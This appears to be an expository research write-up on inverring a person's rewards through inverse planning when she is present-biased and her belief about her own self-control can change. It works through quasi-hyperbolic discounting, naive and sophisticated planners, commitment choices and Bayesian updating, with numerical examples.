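# Modeling changing beliefs about one's own self-control in inverse planning

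## Present bias, beliefs about self-control, and inverse planning

Inverse planning infers what a person wants from what the person does. An observer models how someone with given wants would plan and act, then works backwards from the actions to the wants that best account for them. If the model of planning is wrong, the inferred wants can be wrong too, and people depart from ideal planning in systematic ways. One is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is pleasant or unpleasant right now. A present-biased person also plans around a belief, accurate or not, about how biased she will be in the future. That belief can change as she watches herself keep or break her plans.

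Suppose that for five weeks a woman decides every Sunday to do her accounts on Wednesday, and every Wednesday she puts them off. On the sixth Sunday she pays a small fee for a deadline, with a penalty if she misses it, and that Wednesday she does the accounts. The week after, she pays again. She may now care more about having her accounts in order, or her self-control may have changed. It is also possible that neither has changed, and that she no longer believes on Sundays that she will stick to her plan on Wednesday.

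### Discounting with a bias toward now

The standard economic model of impatience is exponential discounting: each period of delay shrinks the value of an outcome by the same factor δ. A person who discounts this way never changes her mind about two future dates merely because they have come closer. Present bias adds one parameter. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, a survey of the field, give the usual formula, which rearranges to

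$$U_t = u_t + \beta\,(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \delta^3 u_{t+3} + \dots)$$

Here $u_t$ is the person's utility in period t, or how good or bad that period is for her, and $U_t$ is what she tries to maximize when she chooses in period t. The factor β lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of all future periods by the same proportion, whether they come tomorrow or in ten years. At β = 1 the formula is exponential discounting. A lower β means weaker self-control. Economists call the rule quasi-hyperbolic discounting because it approximates the hyperbolic curves that psychologists had earlier proposed for animals and people. Phelps and Pollak introduced it in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next, and David Laibson applied it in the 1990s to conflicts within one person.

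*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives an example of the reversal that β produces. On February 1 someone must choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Suppose each hour of work reduces utility by one unit, δ is 1 and β is 0.8. In February both dates are in the future, so β discounts both losses, to 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 and 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, and she picks the seven hours. On April 1 the seven hours are immediate and count as the full 7, while the eight hours still count as 6.4, so she puts the work off. Any β below 7/8 gives the same reversal.

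In *Present Bias*, a review of twenty years of this research, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) show why a low δ cannot replace β. Someone who discounts exponentially and cares just 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow must value a day one year away at 0.99 to the power 365, or about 0.026 of today, and nobody is that impatient over a year. A β slightly below 1 allows the short-run impatience without such steep discounting over a year. They also stress that the formula discounts utility and not money. Whether a payment arrives on Friday or Monday may make no difference to when a person eats, rests or works, and in that case her choice between the two dates carries no information about β.

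### What a person expects of herself

The formula ranks outcomes at a given moment, but it does not by itself determine what the person does, because the value of waiting today depends on what she will do tomorrow. Economists therefore treat the person at each date as a separate decision-maker who controls only the current choice and must predict the later ones. To predict them, she needs a belief about her future bias, and this belief is a separate quantity from the bias itself.

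In the 1999 paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin compare the two extreme beliefs. A naive person is present-biased now but expects not to be later. A sophisticated person knows exactly how biased she will be. In their main example, someone must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13, and the report is worth the same whenever she writes it. β is 1/2, so a present-biased person counts future losses at half their value. A person without present bias writes the report in the first week and misses the worst film. The naive person waits, because missing the first film is a loss of 3 now, while missing the second counts as only 2.5. She reasons the same way for the next two weeks and ends up missing the best film. The sophisticated person also waits on the first Saturday. On the second, she sees that if she waited again,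 she would also put the report off on the third and miss the last film. She writes the report on the second Saturday because that future loss counts as 6.5, which is more than the 5 she loses by writing it now.

The naive and the sophisticated person in this example have the same tastes and the same β, yet they finish two weeks apart. An observer who assumed they were unbiased would also get their tastes badly wrong. An unbiased person misses the film she values least, so the observer would conclude from the naive person's behaviour that the fourth film was her least favourite.

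Most people probably sit somewhere between the extremes. In a working paper whose published version appeared in 2001, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, add a second parameter, β̂ (read "beta-hat"), for the value of β that a person expects her future selves to have. This is her self-belief. A naive person has β̂ = 1 and a sophisticated person has β̂ = β. A partially naive person has a β̂ somewhere between β and 1: she expects some trouble, but less than she will have. It is also possible to err the other way, with β̂ below β, and Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, study such pessimists alongside the optimists. (They write the bias as a factor b above 1 that inflates present costs, so their b corresponds to 1/β.)

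Invented numbers for the woman with the accounts illustrate the role of β̂. The work has a disutility of 6 on the day and brings benefits worth 10 later; β is 0.5 and δ is 1. On Sunday, both amounts lie in the future, so doing the accounts on Wednesday is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 and she wants to do them. On Wednesday, the effort counts in full and the value is 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, so she leaves them. On Sunday, she predicts her Wednesday choice by making the Wednesday calculation with β̂ in place of β. The result, 10β̂ − 6, is positive whenever β̂ exceeds 0.6. With β̂ at 1, or even at 0.7, she confidently expects to do the accounts and considers a deadline a waste of money.

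With β̂ at 0.5, she foresees the failure. Suppose the deadline carries a penalty of 5, payable some time after Wednesday. On Wednesday, missing the deadline would feel like −2.5, which is worse than the −1 of doing the work, so she would do it. On Sunday, the deadline is therefore worth 2 to her, and she will pay a fee of 1 for it.

A purchase like this is a commitment, a choice that restricts or penalizes one's own later choices. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, showed that present bias can motivate consumers to constrain themselves, for example by holding savings in an asset that they cannot sell immediately. Economists therefore often treat commitment as a sign of sophistication, or at least of some self-doubt. O'Donoghue and Rabin think economists draw this inference too quickly. Someone who always buys snacks in small packets may be guarding against her own appetite,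 but she may just as well be wrongly predicting each time that she will not want many. They also report that economists have had much less success estimating naivete than β, because estimating naivete requires clean data on choices that reveal what people predict about themselves, and such data are scarce.

In nearly all of these models, β̂ is a constant that the modeller picks. O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge in a footnote to their 2000 paper that their analysis needs a person who never fully learns her own bias, or who keeps underestimating it in each case even after she has recognized it in general. For the woman with the accounts, this assumption looks implausible by about the third week. The economist Robert Strotz had already remarked in 1955 that someone who keeps abandoning his plans "may learn to distrust his future behavior". Ali (2011) takes up this remark in *Learning Self-Control*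 and makes β̂ depend on experience. Ericson and Laibson, however, list people's apparent failure to learn about their own bias among the field's open questions.

### Working backwards from choices

Seen from the observer's side, a reward (the numerical value the person places on outcomes before present bias enters), a β and a β̂ together yield a prediction of what she will do. The prediction should not be certain, because people slip and because no model is complete. The usual remedy is the softmax rule, under which the probability of an action grows with its expected utility:

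$$P(a) \propto e^{\alpha\,EU(a)}$$

The parameter α sets how reliably the person takes the better option. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows, the probability that she takes the better option approaches 1. On an ordinary Wednesday the woman rates doing the accounts 1 unit below leaving them. She does them anyway with probability 0.27 if α = 1 and about 0.05 if α = 3. A planner model is a rule of this kind that turns a reward, β, β̂ and α into action probabilities.

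Bayes' rule runs the planner model in reverse. Write R for the reward. Then

$$P(R,\beta,\hat\beta,\alpha \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid R,\beta,\hat\beta,\alpha)\; P(R,\beta,\hat\beta,\alpha)$$

The last term is the prior, which is how plausible each combination was before the observer saw anything. The term before it is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed actions under the planner model, given that combination. Their product, rescaled to sum to 1, is the posterior. The posterior for R alone represents what the observer has learned about what the person wants.

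Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for planners with time-inconsistent preferences, using a hyperbolic discount curve in place of the β in the formula above. Their motivating example is a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who treats every departure from ideal planning as random noise may predict the next cigarette very well and still conclude that the person values smoking. In one of their tests, an agent ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. When the inference allowed for temptation, the same three observations modestly favored the café instead, with a posterior probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred it.

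An observer who sees only missed Wednesdays cannot tell present bias from not valuing the accounts much. The woman above values the accounts at 10 and has a β of 0.5. For a second woman, who has no present bias but values them at only 5, doing them is worth 5 − 6 = −1, the same as for the first woman on the day. The softmax rule therefore gives both women the same probability of failing each week, so the observer's relative confidence in the two explanations never changes, however many failures they see. Only a different sort of choice, such as paying for a deadline, can change it.

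Calling R "what she wants" involves a judgement, since on Wednesday she wants to leave the accounts alone. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue for judging a person's welfare by her long-run view, which means setting β to 1, and work on inverse planning with present bias usually adopts this approach. Ericson and Laibson are more cautious, and prefer the term "present-focused" to "present-biased" because they think "bias" implies a mistake.

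### Hidden quantities that change

In the model of Evans and colleagues, an agent is either naive or sophisticated, and its type never changes. To let the agent's belief about its own self-control change, the observer has to treat that belief as a latent state, meaning a quantity that affects behaviour, is not directly observed, and can change over time. Time is divided into episodes, each a complete decision problem such as one week's accounts.

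The simplest model with a latent state is a hidden Markov model with two states. Suppose the woman is either confident (β̂ = 1) or doubtful (β̂ = 0.5) in any given week. Under the transition rule, her state this week depends only on her state last week. She stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Each state also has its own probabilities for what the observer can see. With the numbers above and α = 1, and if she takes her own Wednesday forecast as certain, she buys the deadline with probability 0.73 when doubtful and 0.27 when confident, so one purchase is only modest evidence of doubt. Each week the observer uses Bayes' rule to update his beliefs about her state based on what she did, then applies the transition rule to get his prior for the next week. If he gave doubt a probability of 10 percent just before the first purchase, he gives it 23 percent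 after that purchase, 52 percent after a second in the following week and 74 percent after a third the week after that.

Researchers already infer other hidden quantities that change. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), the latent state is the user's preferences, which stay constant for a while and then switch, up to a fixed number of times. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the woman's situation. It studies an observer who tries to infer the reward of someone still learning to act well, and it proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. The learner becomes more skilled at getting what she wants, but neither paper concerns a person's belief about her own self-control. Economists have models in which that belief changes, and machine-learning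 researchers have models that recover a reward from a biased planner, but no published model appears to infer both the reward and the path of β̂.

The difficulty of joining them already appears in the accounts. Suppose the observer sees only actions: five weeks with no deadline and no accounts, then weeks with both. Each row of this table, built from the same invented numbers, produces that record if choice noise is small.

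| What changed after week five | Later benefit of the accounts | β | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her values | 5, then 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Her self-control | 10 | 0.3, then 0.5 | 0.3, then 0.5 |
| Her self-belief | 10 | 0.5 | 1, then 0.5 |

In the first row, the accounts were not worth the effort in the early weeks, so she had no use for a deadline. In the second row, less obviously, she starts paying for a deadline because her self-control improves. At β = 0.3 she knew that even the penalty would not get her to work, so she did not buy the deadline; at 0.5 it works and is worth buying. In the third row, she learns that she has less self-control than she thought. If the observer had also heard her predict every Sunday that she would do the accounts, he would have reason to favour the third row, since in the other two she did not expect to do them.

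An observer whose planner model fixes both β and β̂ at 0.5 can use only the explanation in the first row. He will conclude that she cared little about her accounts until the sixth week, although she cared all along. Letting β̂ change removes this error, but it also adds another possible explanation for a change in behaviour. If the reward and β can change as well, the observer has to infer three changing quantities from the same few actions. What can he still learn about the reward when only β̂ can change, and how much of that can he still learn when all three can?

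## How a self-belief shapes planning within one episode

Suppose that on Tuesday, for a fee of 1, the woman with the accounts can buy a commitment that guarantees she will do them on Wednesday. Doing them still lowers her utility by 6 and raises it by 10, with the gain now arriving on Thursday, and β = 0.5 and δ = 1 as before. To decide whether to buy the commitment, she has to simulate her own Wednesday choice, and the modeler has to decide which preferences she uses in that simulation.

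### A choice simulated inside a choice

In the planner of Evans and colleagues, the probability that an agent in state s takes action a follows from two linked equations:

$$C(a;s,d)\propto e^{\alpha\,EU_{s,d}[a]}$$

$$EU_{s,d}[a]=\frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

U(s, a) is the utility of the action, and s′ and a′ are the next state and the next action. The delay d is how many steps ahead the agent is imagining, which is 0 when it acts for real, and k sets how steeply it discounts. To value an action, the agent discounts the action's utility for delay d. It then imagines the state that follows and what it will choose there, and adds the expected utility of that choice at delay d + 1. Calculating that expected utility requires imagining the choice after it, and so on until a final state, which is worth 0.

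The naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they simulate a future choice, a′. The naive agent draws a′ from C(s′, d + 1) because it assumes its future self will still measure delays from now. The sophisticated agent draws a′ from C(s′, 0) because it expects its future self to measure delays from the moment of that choice. Both agents value the result of the imagined choice at delay d + 1, because the present self is deciding whether to bring it about.

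With k = 1, the recursion reproduces the woman's change of preference between Tuesday and Wednesday. On Tuesday, the cost is one day away and the payment two, so doing the task on Wednesday is worth −6/2 + 10/3 = 1/3. On Wednesday, it is worth −6 + 10/2 = −1, the same as with β = 0.5. A naive planner simulates Wednesday's choice using Tuesday's value of 1/3, so at α = 3 it expects to do the task with probability 0.73. A sophisticated planner uses Wednesday's value of −1 and correctly expects a probability of 0.05.

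*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) defines naive and sophisticated policies for any form of discounting, not only hyperbolic. A policy (a rule for choosing in every situation) is naive if each action it takes belongs to some plan that is best from that point on, whether or not the agent will stick to the plan. It is sophisticated if each action is best given that the same policy will make all the later choices. The paper also defines a resolute policy, which follows the plan that looked best at the start. In its example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step after that have a reward of 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, but once the agent has the membership,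 exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. The resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, the naive agent buys it but doesn't exercise, and the sophisticated agent never buys it.

### What an observer infers with two types

Evans and colleagues define an agent by its beliefs about the world, utilities, type, k and α. The type determines whether the agent discounts and, if it does, whether it is naive or sophisticated. The observer starts from independent uniform priors and computes the posterior over a grid of combinations.

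Their agents walk through a small grid to a place to eat. One takes the shortest route to the vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Unless choice noise is very high, the observer concludes that this agent is naive. It must value the café more than the doughnuts, since it set out for the café, but not so much more that it would have walked past the shop. Another agent takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The observer can interpret this as sophistication, provided that the value of the café and the strength of discounting are in balance, because an agent that valued the café highly enough could have walked past the doughnut shop without going in.

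In three experiments, Evans and colleagues tested whether people draw the same conclusions as the model. The 120 subjects in the first experiment had already seen two episodes suggesting that the agent liked the café, and they knew that the agent was well informed. One group rated explanations of the short route and gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation. The other group rated explanations of the detour and gave the highest ratings to avoiding temptation. In the second experiment, subjects did not see the earlier episodes and were not told that the agent was well informed. They wrote explanations in their own words, 31 for the short route and 40 for the detour, and cited false beliefs and plain preferences more often than time inconsistency. The model and the subjects agreed on the three leading explanations for each route. The model ranks time inconsistency lower because even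 an inconsistent agent takes these routes only if its utilities fall within a narrow range.

The third experiment used the record of two doughnut meals and one café meal. Of 50 subjects, 54 percent inferred that the agent preferred the café, and the model gave that preference a posterior probability of 0.59. Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 points, but the usual 95 percent margin for 50 yes-or-no answers is about 14, so the data also fit an even split. All three experiments compare a model's inferences with those of human observers. The agents were fictional and had no real preferences to recover, and Evans and colleagues themselves ask for a better standard than human judgement.

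Because an agent's type is fixed, the observer must attribute any change in its behaviour between meals to differences between the episodes or to noise. The agent can still update its beliefs about the world by Bayes' rule, as it does when it walks to the noodle shop and sees that the shop is closed. A review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), places inverse planning in a line of cognitive science whose models let agents act on false beliefs. Those beliefs are about the world, such as whether the noodle shop is open. The agent's belief about its own later choices is part of its type, so no observation changes it.

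### Replacing the types with a number

With β̂, the simulated self can have any degree of bias. Sarver's (2024) lecture slides, *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, set out the noise-free calculation in two steps. The first is to find what a fully sophisticated person whose bias really was β̂ would do at each future date. In the second, the actual person, with her actual β, chooses her best action now, assuming her future selves will behave that way. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2021) extend a recursive treatment of naive quasi-hyperbolic discounting to problems without a last period.

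An observer also needs choice noise, which O'Donoghue and Rabin's model lacks, while Evans and colleagues have noise but no β̂. Putting the two together gives, for δ = 1,

$$\hat C(a;s)\propto e^{\alpha\,(U(s,a)+\hat\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\hat V(s')])}$$

$$\hat V(s)=\sum_a \hat C(a;s)\,\big(U(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[\hat V(s')]\big)$$

$$C(a;s)\propto e^{\alpha\,(U(s,a)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\hat V(s')])}$$

The first line gives the choices she predicts for her future selves. The second adds up what those choices would bring her, without any present bias. The third gives the choice she actually makes, which depends on β̂ only through $\hat V$. Setting β̂ = β yields the sophisticated agent of Evans and colleagues, but with a quasi-hyperbolic discount curve. Setting β̂ = 1 comes close to their naive agent, whose simulated choice is noisier because at delay 1 it has already multiplied every utility by the discount.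 With α = 1, their naive agent would expect to do the Wednesday task with probability 0.88, while a person with β̂ = 1 would expect 0.98. The difference disappears as α grows.

The equations also fix what she believes about her beliefs. O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that a person thinks her future selves will share her present β̂, and call this "complete naivete about her naivete". They also require her to predict the same action for a given date whenever she thinks about it. Sarver shows that without this requirement, a person could procrastinate forever even if her β̂ were always correct. Suppose a sophisticated person faces a task with no deadline, and would rather wait one period than act now but would rather act now than wait two. She can consistently expect to act at every even date, or at every odd one. If she switched between the two expectations each period, she would always believe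 that she was about to act, and never would. A model that lets beliefs change has to rule out this switching within an episode, or it will produce procrastination that has nothing to do with misjudged self-control.

Without noise, the woman's forecast still depends on whether 10β̂ exceeds 6. At β̂ = 0.65, she expects to do the task without the commitment, so not buying it appears to be worth 2 and buying it only 1. She doesn't buy it, and on Wednesday she doesn't do the task. At β̂ = 0.55, she expects to fail without the commitment, so not buying it appears to be worth 0 and buying it still 1. She pays for it and does the task. Her choices on both days change only when β̂ crosses 0.6, so lowering it from 0.65 to 0.55 changes them but lowering it from 1 to 0.65 does not.

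Choice noise makes her probability of buying the commitment change gradually around β̂ = 0.6 instead of jumping. With α = 3, and with the noise included in her simulation of Wednesday, she buys it with probability 0.94 at β̂ = 0.5, 0.87 at 0.55, 0.13 at 0.65 and 0.05 at 1. An observer who sees her buy it therefore learns a lot about which side of 0.6 her belief is on, but little about how far it is from 0.6.

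Longer tasks have several such steps, and they need not run in one direction. Sarver returns to the report and the four Saturday films, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, and works out what someone with β = 0.5 does at every β̂ from 0.5 to 1:

| β̂ | Saturdays on which she predicts she would write it, if still unwritten | When she writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.625 and above | All four | Fourth |
| 0.615 to 0.625 | First, third, fourth | First |
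| 0.6 to 0.615 | First, second, fourth | Second |
| Below 0.6 | Second, fourth | Second |

In the second row, she expects that if she waits, she will put the report off again on the second Saturday and then miss the film worth 8. Half of 8 is more than 3, so she writes the report immediately, as an unbiased person would. Her forecast is wrong, but it leads her to do better than a sophisticated person with the same β. As her belief falls from 1 toward the truth, the week in which she writes the report changes from the fourth to the first and then to the second.

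Kleinberg and colleagues found a similar irregularity in β itself. In one of their planning problems, sophisticated agents with β = 1 and β = 0.1 take the same path, while an agent with β = 0.5 takes a different one. So if two values of β fit the data, an observer cannot assume that the values between them also fit.

Treating a β̂ close to β as sophistication is safe in any single problem if the two are close enough, but O'Donoghue and Rabin show that no margin is safe in every problem. Suppose a person has a β of 0.5 and a β̂ of 0.55, and faces a task with a constant later benefit and a cost that begins at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.9 each period. Doing the task next period seems to cost 0.95, compared with 1 now, so she waits. She expects to act then, because at β̂ = 0.55 a further delay would seem to cost 1.045 times as much as acting. When the next period comes, she faces the same comparison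 as before and waits again. After ten delays the cost is about 613, whereas a sophisticated person would have acted in the first or second period.

Overestimating one's self-control can do far more harm than underestimating it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated person completing a multi-step task never expends more than 1/β times the minimum effort required, and that someone pessimistic about her self-control never expends more than 1/β̂ times that minimum. For an optimist, the worst-case ratio grows exponentially with the size of the task, even if her optimism is slight.

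### When she is unsure of herself

So far she has been certain of her β̂, even when it was wrong. O'Donoghue and Rabin assume this certainty for simplicity, and doubt that their qualitative results would change much if she instead had a probability distribution whose average was too optimistic. That may well be right for procrastination, which they were writing about, but her choice on Tuesday can depend on more than the average. Let q be the probability she assigns to her β being above 0.6 on Wednesday. Leaving out choice noise, skipping the commitment is worth 2q to her and buying it is worth 1, so she buys whenever q is below one half. If she assigns probability 0.4 to a β of 0.9 and 0.6 to a β of 0.5, her average is 0.66 and she buys, although she would not if she were certain that her β was 0.66.

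A distribution over β can mean that a person's self-control varies from day to day, or that it is constant but she does not know its value. These two interpretations are equivalent for a single future choice but differ over several, because a person who is unsure about a constant β can use her first choice to help predict her second.

Sarver (2024), in *Behavioral Characterizations of Naivete*, slides based on research with three colleagues, treats the case in which β varies. Let F be the true distribution of a person's β and F̂ the distribution she expects. She is sophisticated if the two are the same. She is naive if, for every value of β, she assigns no more than the true probability to having that value or a lower one. In a version common in applications, she has either no bias or a bias of known size, and she is naive if she overestimates the chance of having none. A person who is too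 optimistic about her good days and too pessimistic about her bad ones is neither naive nor sophisticated, and comparing the averages of F and F̂ cannot classify her.

### Measuring how naive she is

When β and β̂ are single values, the gap β̂ − β can be a misleading measure of naivete, as an example from Sarver shows. Two people each have 1 unit of money, which they can spend tomorrow or save until the day after. Today each can choose a forced savings plan that pays 2 percent interest or a free account that pays 3 percent. The first person has β = 0 and β̂ = 0.9, a gap of 0.9. The second has β = 0.9 and β̂ = 0.98, a gap of 0.08. In the free account both would spend the money tomorrow, since even 0.9 × 1.03 is less than 1. The first person predicts this, because her β̂ is also 0.9, so she takes the plan and ends up with 1.02. The second expects to save, because 0.98 × 1.03 is slightly more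 than 1, so he declines the plan and then spends the 1. The first person makes the better decision even though her gap is eleven times as large. The ratio (1 − β̂)/(1 − β) also rates her as the more naive of the two.

The size of the error matters less than where it lies. The free account works for anyone with a β above 1/1.03, or about 0.971. A person misjudges what she will do with it only if that threshold lies between her β and her β̂. It does for the second person and not for the first. This suggests comparing the two intervals, and it is in effect what Ahn, Iijima and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Characterizations of Naivete for Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, arrive at from behaviour alone. They call a person sophisticated if she is indifferent between keeping a set of options open and committing to whatever she would actually choose from it, and naive if she prefers to keep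 it open. One person is more naive than another if she turns down more commitments that would have helped her. In the quasi-hyperbolic case, provided that the second person is naive at all, this holds exactly when

$$\hat\beta_1 \ge \hat\beta_2 \ge \beta_2 \ge \beta_1$$

so that the second person's interval fits inside the first's. If neither interval fits inside the other, the two people have no ranking, since each will make mistakes that the other avoids. The definitions assume that options a person does not choose have no effect on her. Someone who finds it tiring to resist a cake would rather not have it on the table even if she is sure to resist, and the test would misread her.

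For a single person with a fixed β, a higher β̂ always means more naivete, so the gap between them is a safe measure of it. The gap can mislead when both change. Suppose her β rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and her β̂ from 0.65 to 0.8, and she faces a task with a cost of 7.5 and a reward of 10, for which the threshold is 0.75. Before the change, she would have failed at the task and known that she would. After it, she would still fail but would expect to succeed, even though the gap has shrunk from 0.15 to 0.1.

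### Ties and slips in the likelihood

An observer needs the planner model to give one probability for each action once the reward, β, β̂ and α are fixed. A model of a sophisticated agent may not do this. Skalse and Abate construct a problem in which an agent can stop at once for 1/2 or go on. If it goes on, it can take 1 at the next step or 2 at the step after. With k = 1, the agent will be indifferent at that next step, because 2 a step later is worth 1. From the start, the 1 is worth 1/2 and the 2 is worth 2/3. An agent that would wait for the 2 should therefore go on, while an agent that would take the 1 loses nothing by stopping. Both policies are sophisticated, but they begin with different actions. Choosing between the actions by a coin toss at each step is not sophisticated, because going on is then worth 7/12, which is more than the 1/2 for stopping.

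The observed agent might expect to break the tie in any of these ways. With α = 10, the probability that it goes on is 0.84 if it expects to wait for the 2, 0.50 if it expects to take the 1, and 0.70 if it gives the two equal chances, even though the reward and the discounting are the same in all three cases. Skalse and Abate adopt the convention that the agent mixes evenly between actions of equal value, which gives a single set of values in every problem with a fixed maximum length. They apply the softmax rule to those values and use the resulting models to study how much of a reward unlimited data could reveal.

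Exact ties matter because they occur at the thresholds where behaviour changes. The woman's Wednesday forecast is tied at β̂ = 0.6, where skipping the commitment is worth 2 or 0 depending on how she expects to break the tie. A grid over β̂ that includes 0.6 will include this tie.

The recursion of Evans and colleagues avoids the difficulty because its simulated choices are noisy, so a tie gives even odds and a near tie gives nearly even odds. But it also assumes the agent foresees that it will sometimes slip. Skalse and Abate's model adds noise only after planning, so an agent that is sophisticated about its discounting is naive about its slips. For the woman on Tuesday, with β̂ = 0.5 and α = 1, the probability of buying the commitment is 0.61 if she foresees her slips and 0.73 if she does not. An observer who uses the wrong version will attribute the difference to her reward or her self-belief.

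A sophisticated agent may have to randomize when a task has no fixed maximum length. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can set off toward a large but distant reward or first collect a small one, after which it will almost certainly face the same choice again. It prefers to collect the small reward now if it expects to set off next time, but prefers to set off now if it expects never to do so later. No deterministic policy is therefore consistent with itself, so every sophisticated policy in this task is random. The agent's choices would vary between occasions without a change in its preferences or beliefs, and without noise in the usual sense.

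### Where the self-belief becomes visible

An observer could learn about the woman's reward, her β and her choice noise from her Wednesday choices, but not about her self-belief, β̂, however many of those choices they saw. By Wednesday, Thursday's payment follows automatically and she has no later decision to predict. Without a commitment, the task is therefore worth −1 to her whatever she believed on Tuesday.

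Tuesday's choice depends on β̂ only for some tasks. Suppose the cost is 6, the fee is 1, and the payment varies. If the payment is below 8, the commitment is not worth its fee, even to someone certain that she would otherwise fail to do the task. If the payment is above 12, she does the task without the commitment, and she expects to do so if her β̂ is 0.5 or more. If the payment is between 8 and 12, whether she pays the fee depends on how far above 0.5 her β̂ is.

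Other choices besides commitments have this property. The detour around the doughnut shop depended on the same kind of prediction, and *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination* (Freeman, 2016) shows that the choice of when to do a task can too. Suppose someone with β = 0.5 can write her report on one day, when it takes 3 units of effort, or on the next, when it takes 5. Half of 5 is less than 3, so she waits, whether she is naive or sophisticated. Now add a third day, when the report takes 8 units. The naive person waits as before, finds on the second day that half of 8 is less than 5, and writes the report on the third. The sophisticated person predicts this delay, compares 3 with half of 8, and writes the report on the first day. The third day changes her choice, although she never uses it, because she predicts that she would use it if she waited.

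## How the self-belief can change between episodes

In the planner model, nothing that happens on Wednesday affects the following week, so the woman starts that week with the same β̂ even if she puts her accounts off again. To let her belief change, a modeler has to add a transition rule, and some of these rules depend on what she did during the week.

### Change without a cause

The simplest transition rules ignore her actions. Psychologists use such rules for other quantities that shift in the course of an experiment. *Validation and Comparison of Non-Stationary Cognitive Models* (2024) compares four of them for the parameters of a diffusion model, which describes how quickly and accurately people make simple decisions. One is a random walk, in which a parameter moves by a normally distributed amount each period. β̂ has to stay between 0 and 1, so a modeler would apply the walk to a transformed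 version of it:

$$z_t=\log\frac{\hat\beta_t}{1-\hat\beta_t},\qquad z_{t+1}=z_t+\sigma\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is a standard normal draw and σ sets the size of a typical step. Under this rule, a self-belief changes gradually, for reasons outside the model, and is as likely to rise as to fall. Without choice noise, the woman buys Tuesday's commitment when β̂ is below 0.6. If she starts at 0.65 and σ is 0.3, she has a 24 percent chance of being below 0.6 a week later. If she starts at 0.9, her chance of being below 0.6 five weeks later is less than half a percent. When β̂ is near 0.6, she buys the commitment in some weeks and not in others.

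The other three rules allow sudden changes. A Lévy flight takes mostly small steps and occasionally a very large one, a mixture random walk combines drift with jumps, and regime switching keeps the parameter constant between jumps. For a self-belief, the obvious jump is between the confident and doubtful states of the two-state model, here called naive and aware. Jumps need not be equally likely in both directions. Let h be the weekly probability that a naive person becomes aware, and r the probability that an aware person becomes naive again. If $A_t$ is the probability that she is aware in week t, then

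$$A_{t+1}=(1-r)A_t+h(1-A_t)$$

With h = 0.1 and r = 0.02, she stays naive for ten weeks on average and aware for fifty, so she starts buying commitment abruptly and continues for a long time. If r = 0, she never forgets what she has learned.

Under all of these rules, whether she did the accounts has no effect on her belief. A modeler could fix this by setting h at 0.2 after a failure and 0.02 after a success. The chance of having become aware would then be 67 percent after five straight failures and 10 percent after five straight successes. But the modeler would have to choose these two numbers, whereas with Bayes' rule, the size of the change follows from the planner model.

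### Learning from her own actions

Bayes' rule can change her belief only if she has some doubt to begin with, and O'Donoghue and Rabin's partially naive person has none. If she is certain that her β is 0.7, no number of missed Wednesdays will change her mind, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. Ali notes that such a person might see her beliefs contradicted in every period.

Suppose instead that she has a probability distribution $p_t$ over the possible values of her β. After taking action $a_t$, she revises it to

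$$p_{t+1}(\beta')\propto p_t(\beta')\,P(a_t\mid R,\beta',\alpha)$$

The last factor is the probability, under the planner model, that someone with bias β′ would do what she just did. Like the observer, she inverts a model of her planning, but she knows her own reward. She learns about her own β in the same way that the agents of Evans and colleagues learn about the world.

For example, she might think that her β is either 0.5 or 0.7. With α = 1, she would do the accounts with probability 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so each missed Wednesday divides the odds in favor of 0.7 by about 2.7. If she starts with a probability of 0.80 on the higher value, one failure lowers it to 0.60 and a second to 0.35. She buys the binding commitment, which costs 1, once this probability falls below one half, which here happens after two failures. She would miss five weeks and buy it in the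 sixth only if she started with a probability between about 0.982 and 0.993. An observer with the right likelihoods can therefore infer how confident a person was at the start from the delay before her first commitment.

A person can also learn from her behavior without forming a belief about her β. In *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024), a naive agent observes when she stopped and then updates her strategy. Suppose a task lowers her utility by 5 on the day she does it, its later benefit shrinks by 2 with each day of delay, and she must finish by day 6. If her β is 0.5, putting the task off gains her 2.5 in today's terms, and each day of delay loses her 1. A naive person always expects to act tomorrow, so she waits until day 6. The next time, she expects that if she puts the task off, she will again wait until day 6. She would lose 6 and gain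 only 2.5, so she does the task on day 0.

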